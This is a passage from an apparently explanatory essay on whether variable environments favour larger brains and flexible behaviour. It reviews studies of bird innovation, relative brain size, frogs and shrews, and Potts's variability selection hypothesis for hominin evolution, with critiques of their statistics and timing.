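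Suppose only one patch in five suits a specialist. With the invented scores from the earlier models, it scores 1 in a suitable patch and 0.2 elsewhere, while a generalist scores 0.6 everywhere. If both settle at random, the specialist averages 0.36 and loses. If it can search for a suitable patch, it wins as long as searching reduces its score by less than 0.4, even though the landscape is just as varied. Crowding would eventually make the good patches less rewarding, which leaves room for generalists elsewhere. A migratory bird can make a similar choice over time, by leaving before its food runs out.

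Because of this ability to search, an animal may specialise even if it can eat other foods. *Are specialists at risk under environmental change?* suggests that generalists may accept poor food because they cannot wait for better, while a specialist may have more time to look and could switch if its preferred food disappeared. Other specialists cannot switch. Bolnick and colleagues report that some individuals of the sea slug *Placida dendritica* starved to death when they had only a species of alga that they did not prefer.

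Selection depends on the conditions that organisms actually meet. Spector, Ding and Boldi (2023), in *Particularity*, note that a successful organism may be terrible at handling challenges it never faces. The variability researchers measure across a landscape can therefore be much greater than the variability that shapes the animals living there.

### Feeding innovations in birds

Ornithology journals have long published short notes on birds doing something unexpected, such as eating a new food or using a new technique to get food. Louis Lefebvre of McGill University and his colleagues have collected these reports in a database to compare how innovative different species are. *Behavioral innovation promotes alien bird invasions* describes a recent version, with more than 3,800 reports from 204 journals.

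Overington, Griffin and colleagues (2011) compared 193 North American bird species in *Are innovative species ecological generalists?*, adjusting for similarities between related species. Species with higher innovation rates used more kinds of habitat but did not have broader diets. They argue that a bird can eat many foods without being flexible about feeding.

*Ecological generalism and behavioural innovation in birds* (Ducatez, Clavel and Lefebvre, 2015) separates 2,339 innovations from 765 species worldwide into new foods and new techniques. The northern cardinals that drank nectar from shrimp plants, described in Cosmos' *For birds innovation is survival*, are an example of a new food. Ducatez and colleagues treat new techniques as better evidence of cognitive ability than new foods, partly because earlier studies had linked only new techniques to brain size.

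| Innovations counted | Linked to habitat breadth? | Linked to diet breadth? |
|---|---|---|
| All kinds, 193 species (Overington and colleagues) | Yes | No |
| New foods, 765 species (Ducatez and colleagues) | Yes | Yes |
| New techniques, 765 species (Ducatez and colleagues) | No | Yes |

The split helps explain the link with habitat. A bird that lives in many habitats comes across more potential foods, so it may try more of them without being cleverer. Consistent with this, Ducatez and colleagues found larger brains in birds with broad diets but not in birds with broad habitats. The two studies had different results for diet, possibly because they covered different regions and species. Even if the worldwide result is right, it does not show the direction of cause. Cleverer birds may be able to add foods to their diet, or a varied diet may favour the evolution of cleverer birds.

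### Who was watching?

The number of innovations reported for a bird species depends partly on how much people watch it. Suppose two species each do something new once in every 1,000 hours of observation. If birdwatchers spend 10,000 hours watching one and 1,000 hours watching the other, they will record about ten innovations for the first and one for the second. Habitat generalists are often common and live near people, so they are likely to be watched more. Longer observation also adds foods to a species' known diet, which could make diet breadth and innovation appear linked when they are not.

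Researchers correct for such biases, for example by allowing for how much ornithologists have published on each species, but they cannot recover behaviour that nobody saw or thought worth reporting. *Innovative birds are less vulnerable to extinction*, in the McGill Reporter, describes a later finding by Ducatez and colleagues that species with more recorded innovations are more likely to have stable or growing populations. Uneven observation may also affect this finding. Declining species may innovate less, or observers may have fewer chances to see them do so.

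Observation bias alone does not easily explain the difference between new foods and new techniques. If habitat generalists merely got more attention, observers should have recorded more of both. However, new techniques may be harder to notice, or too rare to reveal a weak link.

Tests in captivity provide a check that does not depend on chance sightings. Jean-Nicolas Audet, Lefebvre and colleagues tested 203 birds from 15 species in a study described in McGill University's *A model for the evolution of intelligence*. Species with more technical innovations in the wild were better at solving problems. Brain size is less dependable. *Behavioral innovation promotes alien bird invasions* reports essentially no correlation between brain size and technical innovation among 144 introduced bird species, though introduced species are an unusual sample.

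### From a broad diet to a clever animal

A broad diet is a better clue to problem-solving in birds than a broad range of habitats, but still an indirect one. In *The life-history basis of behavioural innovations*, Sol, Sayol and colleagues (2016) doubt that selection favours innovation directly, because the problems that call for it are new or unusual. They suggest that innovation may be a by-product of traits that evolved for other reasons. A summary of their work by CREAF (2016), a Spanish ecological research centre, gives long life as one such trait, because long-lived birds meet more new problems and have more time to benefit from solving them. Generalists also meet new foods more often, which may favour exploration and memory.

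Some specialists may need the same abilities. *Persistence associated with extractive foraging explains variation in innovation in Darwin's finches* links innovation to persistence rather than to a broad diet. Birds that extract hidden food have to keep trying when their first attempts fail, which could also make them more innovative. A bird that eats only a few hard-to-reach foods might then solve more problems than one that eats many easy foods. A bird that opens an unfamiliar box might simply have kept pecking for longer, so its success would need careful interpretation.

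## Brain size and variable habitats across species

Innovation and problem-solving are hard to compare fairly across species, so most large tests of the cognitive buffer hypothesis use brain size, which researchers can measure from museum skulls.

The ecologist Daniel Sol has done much to develop the hypothesis. In *Environmental variation and the evolution of large brains in birds*, he and his colleagues reason that an animal that has learned about its surroundings can switch to another feeding site or food when its usual one runs short. In *Causes and consequences of brain size evolution*, a doctoral thesis that Sol supervised, Sayol Altarriba (2018) explains that this flexibility might make up for the extra time and energy a large brain takes to grow, because an animal that survives longer also has longer to reproduce.

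The hypothesis is that larger brains help animals survive change and that variable environments caused larger brains to evolve. The first claim could be true even if the second is false. For example, a lineage might evolve a large brain in a stable forest, where it helps with finding fruit, and its descendants might later use it to survive northern winters.

### How biologists compare species

In birds, brain size rises roughly with body mass to the power of 0.59, so a bird ten times as heavy as another typically has a brain about four times as large. Biologists measure relative brain size against this trend. For example, the New Caledonian crow and the New Guinea bronzewing, a pigeon, have bodies of similar size, but the crow's brain is three times as large, according to Sayol Altarriba.

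Shared ancestry also complicates comparisons between species. Suppose 20 owl species live in cold places and have large brains, while 20 pigeon species live in warm places and have small ones. If each group inherited its brain size from a single ancestor, the 40 species provide little more evidence than two would. Phylogenetic comparison uses a family tree to estimate how similar any two species should be because of their ancestry. It then gives less weight to similarities that close relatives would probably share anyway, and tests whether habitat and brain size still vary together.

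This comparison, like others of existing species, cannot establish causes. According to *How Can We Study the Evolution of Animal Minds?*, another major drawback is that researchers have to infer past environments from present ones.

### Larger brains in changeable habitats

Sayol and colleagues filled 4,744 skulls from 1,217 bird species with lead shot to measure the space inside. They used 15 years of satellite images to measure how green the vegetation was across each species' range, as a guide to the food supply. They then calculated how much greenness varied within a year and from one year to the next. For birds that do not migrate, they also estimated how long snow lay on the ground.

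Among 835 species that stay in the same region all year, relative brain size rose slightly with all three measures. The estimates imply that a species one standard deviation higher on the axis for cold, seasonal regions has a brain about 4% larger for the same body size. For the axis of year-to-year variation in mild regions, the figure is about 2%. Together the axes explained about 4% of the variation in brain size that remained after adjustment for body size.

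The link between environmental variation and relative brain size remained when Sayol and colleagues allowed for diet type and breadth, forest living, the time young take to develop, mating system, and whether birds nest or feed in groups. They had complete data for only 242 species. The link also varied between groups of birds. Environmental variation explained 44% of the differences in relative brain size among owls and 19% among woodpeckers and their relatives, though the samples contained only 21 and 31 species. In the order that includes grouse and pheasants, species in more variable habitats tended, if anything, to have smaller brains.

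None of these measures directly captures predictability. Winter is a large but predictable change. Differences between years should be harder to anticipate, and on their own they explained about 4% of the remaining variation in brain size, compared with 2% for seasonal change. This might mean unpredictability matters more, but the two kinds of variation occur in largely the same places, so their effects are hard to separate with these data.

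### Steadier populations

Fristoe, Iwaniuk and Botero (2017), in *Big brains stabilize populations and facilitate colonization of variable habitats in birds*, tested the hypothesis's two claims separately. For the first, they estimated how much the numbers of 126 land-bird species fluctuated around their long-term trends, using an annual survey in which North American volunteers count breeding birds along set routes. Their scale of environmental variability gave high values both to cold regions with changeable temperatures and to hot regions with erratic rain.

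Bird species with small brains for their size had less stable populations in more variable habitats, while species with large brains were about equally stable everywhere, as the first claim predicts. If large-brained birds were simply hardier, their populations should have been steadier in mild habitats too. *Longevity is associated with relative brain size in birds* reports that larger-brained species tend to live longer. Long life doesn't explain the result either, because long-lived birds had steadier populations than short-lived ones only in mild, predictable habitats.

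The evidence is still indirect. The survey did not record how the birds coped with bad years, so the role of flexible behaviour is inferred from brain size. Bird numbers also depend on crowding, which Fristoe and colleagues could account for in only 27 species. The result for those species was in the same direction, but its statistical significance was borderline.

### Which came first?

To test the historical claim, Fristoe and colleagues classified 1,288 non-migratory bird species worldwide by whether their brains were relatively large and whether their habitats were variable. They then used the birds' family tree to estimate how often lineages had switched from one state to another.

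If variable habitats cause large brains to evolve, lineages in those habitats should become large-brained more often than lineages in stable habitats. If large brains instead make variable habitats easier to colonise, large-brained lineages should move into them more often than small-brained ones. Either history could produce the correlation that Sayol and colleagues observed.

Fristoe and colleagues tried several definitions of "large" and "variable", and none supported the first history's prediction that large brains evolved more often in variable habitats. When they divided species at the midpoint on both scales, they found weak evidence that large brains evolved more often in stable habitats instead. The evidence for the second history was strong under most definitions but disappeared under the strictest ones. Parrots, bowerbirds and hornbills appear to have evolved large brains without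 living in especially variable climates. Crows and woodpeckers now live in such climates, but it is unclear whether they did before their brains became larger.

This reverses the causal claim. A large brain that had evolved for other reasons allowed a lineage to enter a variable habitat, or to survive when its home became more variable. Fristoe and colleagues therefore accept that large brains protect birds against change but reject that protection as a general explanation of why those brains evolved.

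Such a reconstruction is less certain than a count of living birds because it infers the past entirely from living species and their present ranges, where the climate may have changed many times. If a lineage moved into a variable habitat and soon evolved a larger brain, both changes would fall on the same branch of the tree, and the method could not reliably determine which came first. Dividing brains into two sizes also hides any growth within a category, such as a large brain becoming larger.

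How variability is measured also matters. A parrot in a stable climate may still have to find fruit that ripens at different times in different places. Fristoe and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of variability could have favoured larger brains in parrots and hornbills. They also warn that if "variability" covers climate, scattered fruit and much else, the cognitive buffer hypothesis combines very different kinds of selection under one name.

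Sayol and colleagues instead estimated the brain size that selection favours in each type of region. In the best-fitting model, the optimum size was larger for resident birds outside the tropics, as the cognitive buffer hypothesis predicts. They concede that the birds' ancestors may already have had large brains when they arrived. Variable habitats could also have both effects, excluding small-brained species and favouring the evolution of even larger brains in those that remain.

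Sayol Altarriba reports that birds evolved larger brains than their mainland relatives after colonising oceanic islands, apparently in part because food is less predictable there. Variable conditions may therefore have enlarged some bird brains, but they probably do not explain why the best-known large-brained groups first evolved.

### Small brains in the same habitats

An average trend can also hide more than one way of coping with variable habitats. In *Alternative ecological strategies lead to avian brain size bimodality in variable habitats*, Fristoe and Botero (2019) divided the world into six kinds of region by climate, mostly temperature. They compared the brain sizes of resident birds in each kind of region with 10,000 random samples from a worldwide list of 1,280 species.

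In most regions, the brain sizes of resident bird species followed a bell curve, with many medium brains and few very large or very small ones. In the coldest regions, where temperatures vary most and are hardest to predict, both large and small brains were unusually common and medium ones were almost absent. Migratory birds that breed in the same regions had the ordinary bell curve, which suggests that winter causes the difference.

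*Big brains or big guts* (Washington University in St. Louis) gives Canada jays and ravens as examples of the large-brained residents, and ptarmigan and spruce grouse of the small-brained ones. Ptarmigan and grouse eat buds, twigs and conifer needles, which are plentiful even in snow but take a large gut to digest. Small-brained residents of these regions also tend to have large bodies, which hold more fat and lose heat more slowly. They tend to lay many eggs too, so their populations can recover from a bad winter.

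Fristoe and Botero suggest that a medium brain is the worst size for a resident bird. It may be too small to solve the problems of winter, yet use too much energy for the bird to maintain a large gut or raise many young. This would explain why medium-brained residents are missing. However, the random samples treated every species as separate evidence, and grouse are close relatives that may have inherited the same way of life. The small-brained group therefore probably contains fewer independent cases than species.

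The small-brained strategy may also have begun elsewhere. Grouse belong to an order with tropical origins, and Fristoe and Botero think the ancestors of grouse already had many of the traits that now help them in the north. Both large-brained and small-brained birds may therefore live in the north more because they already had suitable traits than because they evolved them there.

### When food runs short

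The rival expensive-brain framework starts from the fact that brain tissue uses a lot of energy even when food is scarce. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an animal can find 60 units of energy a day in winter. Its brain needs 10 and the rest of its body needs 50, so it just survives. A brain 50% larger would need 15 units, and the animal would starve unless the larger brain helped it find at least 5 more units a day. If it could find 10 more by foraging flexibly, selection could favour the larger brain. If winter had little food of any kind, selection would favour a smaller brain.

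Frogs are a useful test because many spend winter inactive and live on stored energy, when intelligence can't help them get food. *Seasonality and brain size are negatively associated in frogs* (Luo, Zhong and colleagues, 2017) compared 30 species from the Hengduan Mountains in China. Species from places with more variable temperatures had smaller brains for their body size, but variation in rainfall and the length of the dry season made no clear difference. The result is borderline because the P value reported for the main test is 0.048, just under the usual limit of 0.05, and the test statistic printed beside it would normally give about 0.07 with so few species.

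A larger study, *How hibernation in frogs drives brain and reproductive evolution in opposite directions* (Liao, Jiang and colleagues, 2023), supports the same idea more firmly. It estimated how long 116 species of frogs and toads stay inactive, using local temperatures and the temperature at which each species stops moving. The periods ranged from less than a day to about 250 days. Species with longer inactive periods had relatively smaller brains (a modest correlation of −0.31), along with more fat and larger testes. Frogs with larger guts did not have smaller brains, so the trade-off that Fristoe and Botero propose for birds may not apply to frogs.

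Song, Griesser and colleagues (2023), in *Does the expensive brain hypothesis apply to amphibians and reptiles?*, compared 350 species and found no link between brain size and seasonal change in vegetation. They concede that their measure of food was too crude to detect one. Cold-blooded animals also need less energy when they are cold, so if food becomes scarce only in cold weather, they may face no energy shortage that a large brain would make worse.

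Results from primates are mixed, too. Luo and colleagues cite work by van Woerden and colleagues showing that strepsirrhine species (the group that includes lemurs and lorises) had smaller brains in more seasonal habitats. In a separate paper on monkeys and apes from Africa and Asia, van Woerden and colleagues proposed that large brains buffer the energetic effects of seasonal habitats. These findings are compatible if we distinguish the food in a habitat from the food an animal eats. A monkey that switches skilfully between foods might eat steadily through a lean season, while a lemur in an equally seasonal forest goes hungry.

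Some mammals' brains shrink for the winter. *Captivity alters behaviour but not seasonal brain size change* (2025) reports that the brains of wild common shrews were about 7.5% smaller in winter than in summer, and those of captive shrews about 6.2% smaller. *Profound seasonal shrinking and regrowth of the ossified braincase* reports that the depth of the braincase in weasels falls by 15.5% between youth and the following spring, and that males then regain part of it. These findings suggest that the energy saved in winter can outweigh the disadvantages of a smaller brain, even in an active hunter. Because the changes occur within one lifetime, they do not show how seasonality affects the evolution of brain size across species.

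### Social life and diet

Most large brains may have evolved for reasons other than variable climates. According to the social brain hypothesis, large brains evolved because animals in complex groups must keep track of one another and manage their relationships.

The best evidence comes from primates, and part of it again concerns the order of events. According to *Socioecological complexity in primate groups and its cognitive correlates*, stable foraging groups appeared when primates became active by day, whereas only a few lineages, most of them recent, use tools or extract hidden food. The paper therefore proposes that primates first formed large groups for protection against predators, then evolved large brains to hold the groups together, and only later used those brains to find better food. This sequence was also reconstructed from living species, so it has the same weaknesses as the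 one for birds.

Social explanations of brain size have some support outside primates. *Social fish have larger brains and greater relative telencephalon sizes* (2025) compares two wild populations of one fish species and reports larger brains in the more social one. Because the study covers only two populations, a difference in predators could also explain the result.

Birds fit the social hypothesis poorly. *Sociality, ecology and developmental constraints predict variation in brain size across birds* (Hardie and Cooney, 2022) compared 1,886 species. Species with weak, seasonal pair bonds had brains about 6% smaller than solitary species, and species with strong pair bonds had brains no larger than solitary species. Birds that defend a territory all year had brains about 4% larger than birds that defend none. Hardie and Cooney suggest that competition may be more mentally demanding than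 cooperation. However, pair bonds are a narrow measure of social life and show little about how birds deal with the rest of a flock.

How a bird gets its food mattered at least as much. Species that glean food from leaves or bark had brains about 7% larger than those that fly out from a perch to catch insects in the air. None of these factors explained much more than 1% of the variation in relative brain size, and their importance differed between groups of birds. Hardie and Cooney did not test environmental variability, so their results can't be used to compare its importance with that of social life, but neither explains most of the variation.

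The dietary explanation has its best evidence in primates. *An intraspecific appraisal of the social intelligence hypothesis* contrasts spider monkeys, which eat unpredictable fruit, with howler monkeys, which eat leaves available everywhere. The spider monkeys have relatively larger brains. A phylogenetic analysis by DeCasien and colleagues found the same link between diet and brain size across many primates, while social life did not predict brain size in their data. *Ecological not social factors explain brain size in cephalopods* also favours ecology in the invertebrate group that includes octopuses and squid.

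Eating fruit could favour larger brains because an animal has to remember where and when fruit ripens, and because fruit supplies more energy than leaves do. The correlation between fruit-eating and brain size cannot by itself separate these two explanations. Scattered, short-lived fruit also makes an environment variable, in a way that climate records may miss. The dietary explanation therefore overlaps with the cognitive buffer hypothesis, but it emphasises food that is hard to find rather than harsh winters.

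### Does a larger brain mean better problem-solving?

All these comparisons use brain size as a proxy for flexible intelligence. Sayol Altarriba defends this for birds because large-brained birds have especially large associative areas, which combine information and help to form new behaviour. Larger-brained carnivores, primates and fish also do better in problem-solving experiments. In *A larger brain confers a benefit*, male guppies with larger brains did better when they had to learn to find a mate, though it is unclear whether they perceived, learned or remembered better.

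Whether to measure brain size in absolute terms or relative to body size is less certain. The two measures can rank species in opposite orders. An ostrich, for example, has a larger brain than a chickadee but a smaller one for its body size. In primates, absolute brain size predicts performance in cognitive tests better than relative brain size does, according to *Socioecological complexity in primate groups and its cognitive correlates*. *Ecological not social factors explain brain size in cephalopods* describes a comparison of mammals and birds in which self-control also increased with absolute brain size but was only weakly linked to relative size. Nearly all the studies of variable habitats use relative size. If absolute size predicts ability better, a bird whose brain is 4% larger than expected for its body size might gain very little ability from the difference.

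*Reconsidering the evolution of brain, cognition, and behavior in birds and mammals* suggests that extra brain tissue may also store more information or provide finer control of the senses and movement. Many large-brained northern birds get through winter by eating food they hid earlier in the year, which may depend more on remembering where the food is than on solving new problems.

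## The climate and fossil record of human evolution

Biologists who compare living birds have to infer when large brains evolved and in what climate. Hominins, in contrast, left fossils and stone tools in sediments that geologists can date, and these sediments often contain traces of the lakes, plants and animals of the time. Researchers can therefore check whether new species, new tools and larger brains appeared when the climate was unstable. However, they have few fossils, and only one lineage led to living humans.

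### Rival accounts of hominin habitats

*Environmental Hypotheses of Hominin Evolution* (Potts, 1998) compared variability selection with several rival ideas. Supporters of the savanna hypothesis used it to explain upright walking, stone tools and larger brains. The woodland hypothesis holds that early hominins evolved mainly among trees. The seasonality hypothesis emphasises changes that each individual lives through, such as wet and dry seasons.

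The evidence points to woodland at some early hominin sites and savanna at others. Hominins at Aramis in Ethiopia lived in woodland or forest 4.4 million years ago, while those at Laetoli in Tanzania, more than half a million years later, probably lived on dry savanna. Chemical evidence from ancient soils suggests that open grassland became a lasting feature of East Africa only within about the last million years, long after hominins had begun walking upright and making tools.

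In the 1980s the palaeontologist Elisabeth Vrba proposed the turnover-pulse hypothesis. She argued that global cooling about 2.5 million years ago spread grassland across Africa, so that many mammal species died out and many others arose in a short burst. The first members of our genus, *Homo*, would have been part of that burst. Many African antelope species do appear or vanish at about that time. But when Behrensmeyer, Potts and others allowed for uneven fossil sampling in the Turkana basin of Kenya and Ethiopia, they found that species there came and went over a long period, mostly between 2.5 and 1.8 million years ago, rather than in a burst.

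| Hypothesis | Proposed cause | What researchers should find |
|---|---|---|
| Savanna | A long drying trend | Hominins increasingly tied to grassland |
| Woodland | Life among trees | Hominins mostly at wooded sites |
| Seasonality | Changes within a lifetime | Hominins in strongly seasonal places |
| Turnover pulse | A rapid shift to a cooler, drier climate | Many mammal species appearing and vanishing together |
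| Variability selection | Large swings over thousands of years | New traits in unstable periods, and hominins that persist as habitats change |

### The case for variability selection

In Potts's account, a lineage might spend thousands of years in a wet landscape and then thousands more in a dry one. Genes that help only in wet conditions spread for a while and then become a handicap. Over many reversals, selection should build up genes that help their carriers cope with a range of settings, including new ones. This requires no foresight, because these genes spread only through their past success.

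Potts accepts that most species respond to a changing climate by following their habitats, as an antelope does when grassland shifts north. His hypothesis requires that hominins instead stayed where they were and coped with the change, or moved into unfamiliar places.

Some of his predictions are hard to test. He allows that the earliest hominins may have used many habitats from the start, or begun in one and expanded into others later. The hypothesis fits both histories, so evidence about the first hominins' habitats can hardly count against it.

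Potts's best evidence comes from Olorgesailie, a former lake basin in southern Kenya. Its sediments record 16 major changes to the landscape between 992,000 and 493,000 years ago, during which the lake repeatedly disappeared and returned. The changes were about 31,000 years apart on average, but five of them came within about 18,000 years. Stone tools occur throughout the sequence, whether the lake was large, small or absent, and they are not consistently more common in any one kind of setting.

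This fits variability selection better than a preference for a single habitat. But toolmakers did not occupy the basin continuously. Some groups may have left when conditions worsened, and others may have arrived when they improved. The tools cannot show whether the same population lived through each change.

The large animals at Olorgesailie also changed. In *Climate and human evolution*, Potts describes how specialised grazers, including zebras, elephants and pigs, died out about half a million years ago, while smaller relatives that could change their diets survived. This contrast helped give him the idea of variability selection, although a more varied diet does not necessarily involve better problem-solving.

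Combe Grenal, a rock shelter in France, provides more direct evidence of behaviour. Neanderthals used the site between about 140,000 and 50,000 years ago, in periods of both icy steppe and temperate forest. They hunted mainly red deer for about 40,000 years, despite several swings in climate, and switched slowly to reindeer when full glacial conditions returned. Yet their limbs and faces seem adapted to the cold. Potts concludes that Neanderthals combined flexible behaviour with bodies suited to a particular climate. Their slow change of prey also suggests that their flexibility had limits.

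Potts rejects the view of some evolutionary psychologists that the mind is a set of special-purpose mechanisms, each of which evolved to solve a problem that recurred throughout the Pleistocene, the epoch that began about 2.6 million years ago. He objects that landscapes kept changing. This objection is strongest for problems such as finding food and water. Choosing a mate or detecting a cheat may have posed much the same problem beside a lake as on dry ground, so a variable climate need not have changed every problem the mind had to solve.

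### Orbital cycles and unstable periods

*Alternating high and low climate variability* (Potts and Faith, 2015) uses the Earth's orbit to predict when East Africa's climate was unstable. The Earth's axis wobbles in a cycle of about 20,000 years, which changes the season in which the planet is closest to the sun. This strengthens and weakens the monsoon, producing alternating wet and dry phases. The orbit also becomes more and less elongated, in cycles of about 100,000 and 413,000 years. The wobble causes larger swings in rainfall when the orbit is more elongated, because the Earth's distance from the sun then varies more.

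They defined low variability as any time when the elongation of Earth's orbit was at least one standard deviation below its average for the past five million years. This gave 32 periods of high variability, lasting from 19,000 to 328,000 years. They concentrated on the eight longest, which each lasted more than 192,000 years and together cover 42.7% of the five million years.

Sediments support the predicted climate pattern. The variability of wind-blown dust in Arabian Sea mud rose or fell as predicted at 53 of 60 transitions between periods. Dark layers in Mediterranean mud, which form when heavy African rains swell the Nile, matched at 37 of 59. Random guesses would match about half the time. At Olorgesailie, 21 of 30 changes in the landscape fell between 1.1 and 0.9 million years ago, an interval that lies within one of the eight long periods and makes up less than a third of the sequence.

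Potts and Faith then asked how many events in hominin evolution fell within the eight periods. Unstable periods make up so much of the record that several events would fall within them by chance. To estimate how many, they placed the events at random across the five million years, 5,000 times, and each time counted those that fell within an unstable period.

| Events | Matches | Chance of at least that many |
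|---|---|---|
| First appearances of species in East Africa | 8 of 9 | 2.4% |
| Last appearances of species in East Africa | 4 of 7 | 69.2% |
| New stone-tool traditions and dispersals from Africa | 6 of 7 | 4.1% |

The first and third results are suggestive but fragile. If each first appearance has a 51.5% chance of matching, a simple binomial calculation closely reproduces the 2.4% figure for eight matches but gives about 11% for seven. A similar calculation for tools and dispersals gives about 17% for five matches. One new date in either group could therefore remove the statistical significance, and a standard correction for running three tests would also remove it.

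The events are not fully independent either. The six matches for tools and dispersals come from only three unstable periods, and three of the six fall in the most recent one, between 358,000 and 50,000 years ago. The one event that does not match is the start of the Lomekwian, the oldest known stone-tool tradition, which began shortly before an unstable period.

Better preservation does not seem to explain the pattern. Potts and Faith found that East African fossil sites sample unstable periods about as often as expected from the length of those periods. At Hadar in Ethiopia, the long unstable period has produced only 24 specimens of *Australopithecus afarensis*, compared with 90 from the rest of the sequence. Fewer fossils should make first appearances in unstable periods harder to find, so their true match with instability could be closer than the test suggests.

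Dating is a bigger problem for the causal claim. A species' first known fossil gives only the latest date at which the species could have originated. Potts and Faith counted an event as a match if any part of its possible date range overlapped an unstable period. The first African *Homo erectus* fossil dates from between 1.90 and 1.88 million years ago, and the relevant period began 1.888 million years ago. The species must have appeared no more than about 8,000 years after the instability began, and possibly before it. The earliest *Homo* fossil, from between 2.80 and 2.75 million years ago, is similarly close to the start of another unstable period. If these species arose before the instability began, it could not have caused their origin.

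Potts and Faith also looked at where *Homo* went after leaving Africa. By about 1.66 million years ago, hominins lived both in northern China and near the equator in Java. Pollen from the Chinese site shows that the vegetation changed from about 60% grassland and dry-country plants to almost entirely woodland plants, and tools were found in several layers there. This is good evidence that hominins did not simply follow one habitat across Asia. It is weaker evidence for greater intelligence, since Shultz and Maslin (2013) point out in *Early Human Speciation, Brain Expansion and Dispersal Influenced by African Climate Pulses* that the early hominins at Dmanisi, in Georgia, had small brains and crude tools.

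### Lakes and larger brains

Shultz and Maslin used ancient lakes to track East Africa's past climate. For each 50,000-year span, they counted how many of seven basins held deep, short-lived lakes or shallow alkaline ones. Many of the deep lakes filled and dried up in time with the wobble of the Earth's axis, repeatedly transforming the land around them.

About 1.9 million years ago, at least five of the seven basins held lakes, which happened in only one other period. *Homo erectus* appeared at about the same time. Its brain was more than 80% larger than *Australopithecus afarensis*'s and about 40% larger than *Homo habilis*'s. *A. afarensis* had disappeared from the fossil record about a million years earlier, so the comparison with *H. habilis* better shows how suddenly brain size increased. Neither figure adjusts for *H. erectus*'s larger body.

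Later brain growth in Africa, by contrast, occurred mainly in dry periods with few lakes, so the appearance and disappearance of lakes might help to explain one large increase but not the later ones. Shultz and Maslin chose the best-fitting combination of several climate records, a method that can produce accidental matches when there are few large evolutionary changes to explain. They conclude that climate variability may be too simple an explanation, and that social life and competition between hominins may also have mattered.

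The timing also fits Potts's hypothesis poorly. In 1998 he linked rapid brain growth between 780,000 and 130,000 years ago to large swings in global climate, recorded in the shells of tiny marine organisms. But only about a third of that time falls within the eight long unstable periods of the later orbital scheme, and the specialised grazers disappeared half a million years ago, outside all of them. Global ice and East African rainfall are different measures of variability, and a hypothesis that either could support has more chances of a match.

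### A test on other mammals

Potts and Faith suggested that unstable conditions break up populations, which could cause more species to form and more to die out. If this is true of hominins, other African mammals might show a similar pattern. Cohen, Du and colleagues (2022) tested this prediction in *Plio-Pleistocene environmental variability in Africa and its implications for mammalian evolution*.

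Cohen and colleagues combined 31 environmental records from 17 locations, including pollen, dust, lake sediments and the chemistry of ancient soils. They converted each record to a common scale and measured the spread of the middle half of its values in each block of time. They then averaged these spreads to produce a history of variability that did not depend on a single lake or ocean core.

The researchers took their evolutionary data from large plant-eating mammals of eastern Africa, such as antelopes, pigs and elephants, because hominin fossils are too scarce. They also corrected for missing fossils. *Climatic variability might not drive evolutionary change as much as previously thought* (Stolte, 2022) gives the example of a species found in the first, second and fourth of four periods, which must also have been alive in the third. By counting such gaps, the researchers could estimate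 how much the fossil record misses, and so estimate more reliably when species arose and died out.

The climate results partly support Potts and Faith. Variability in Africa rose and fell in a cycle of about 400,000 years, in step with changes in Earth's orbit, and has tended to increase since about 3.7 million years ago. But Cohen and colleagues found no sign that mammals responded as predicted. They compared rates of species formation and extinction with five measures of variability, allowing for delays of up to half a million years. The 30 correlations averaged −0.09, and none was statistically significant. Local records from the Turkana basin gave a similar result.

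This is a serious challenge, but the test could have missed a moderate effect. The regional comparison had only 14 points in time, so a correlation would normally have to exceed about 0.52 to be significant. Each point covered a 250,000-year block, the finest division the fossils allowed. The unstable period that began 1.888 million years ago takes up just over half of one block and less than a quarter of the next, which removes much of the contrast between stable and unstable times. Cohen and colleagues say their results do not rule out effects of faster cycles.

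They also measured the origin and extinction of species, whereas Potts first proposed variability selection to explain traits. This test would not detect a lineage that became more adaptable without splitting into two species. Its result is more direct evidence against the later claim that unstable periods speed up the formation of species.

It is unclear whether antelopes should have responded to climate variability. Cohen told Stolte that there is no reason to think it would affect only hominins. In Potts's earlier account, however, most mammals may have followed their habitats while hominins adapted to change. That would make variability a weaker explanation, because if many species met the same climate swings and only a few became more adaptable, something else must explain why those few did.

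### The timescale problem

A wet or dry phase in the orbital cycle lasts about 10,000 years, or some 400 hominin generations of 25 years, so no individual would notice the change. In the simulations by Botero and colleagues, change this slow led to adaptive tracking when cues were poor, which raises the question of why hominins would have evolved flexibility instead.

In *Climate and human evolution*, Potts answers that even small advantages in new or changing conditions would spread over many generations. An example with invented numbers shows when this could work. Suppose half of a population of 10,000 are wet-climate specialists and half are a versatile type. The versatile type is 1% less fit than the specialists in wet conditions but 10% fitter in dry ones. After 400 wet generations, only about 180 versatile individuals remain. When the climate turns dry, the versatile type becomes the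 majority in just over 40 generations.

A new mutation might then produce dry-climate specialists that are 1% fitter than the versatile type. A single copy of the mutation would grow to only about 55 copies in the 400 generations before the climate turned wet again. The versatile type therefore stays more common, even though a specialist would overtake it in any phase that lasted long enough.

If the versatile type is 3% less fit than the specialist suited to the current climate, it would probably die out during the first wet phase. Even if it survived and took over, a new dry specialist could replace it within a single dry phase. Potts's answer therefore works in this example only if the specialist's advantage is small, because a large advantage lets the population evolve to match each change in climate.

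Long stable periods are a harder problem for his argument. Under the orbital scheme, the stable period between two of the long unstable ones lasted 110,000 years, from 2.905 to 2.795 million years ago. That is about 4,400 generations, enough for a specialist with an advantage of only 0.3% to spread from one individual to nearly the whole population of 10,000. The versatile type would have survived only if its adaptability had almost no disadvantage or was useful in stable times too. The Mediterranean sediments suggest that this interval was not very stable, which would have helped the versatile type. Potts and Faith acknowledge that an early return to stable conditions could interrupt the process.

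Nobody has measured these disadvantages in extinct hominins. Potts and Faith cite experiments in which bacteria with lower competitive fitness still succeeded because they had more potential for further adaptation. This supports the idea that a lineage can do worse than its competitors at first and better later. But a lineage can have this potential without its individuals being flexible.

Faster climate changes may instead have favored flexible intelligence. The orbital cycle might matter because it makes the climate less reliable from year to year, so individuals often meet conditions their parents did not. Shultz and Maslin report that stronger temperature differences across the Pacific and Indian Oceans between 1.9 and 1.7 million years ago made East African rainfall more variable. Rainfall varied more over both the orbital cycles and the much shorter El Niño cycle, in which Pacific warming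 alters rainfall every few years. A hominin could live through several El Niño cycles and benefit from remembering where to find water in a drought.

This version fits the models of learning better, because conditions would change within a lifetime but could last long enough for experience to be useful. Potts rejected short-term change as the main cause because the swings in the geological record were much larger than seasonal ones and took thousands of years. Even the five rapid changes at Olorgesailie were about 3,600 years apart on average. But he also noted that seasonal and year-to-year changes usually leave no trace in sediments. Their absence from the record is therefore weak evidence that they were unimportant.

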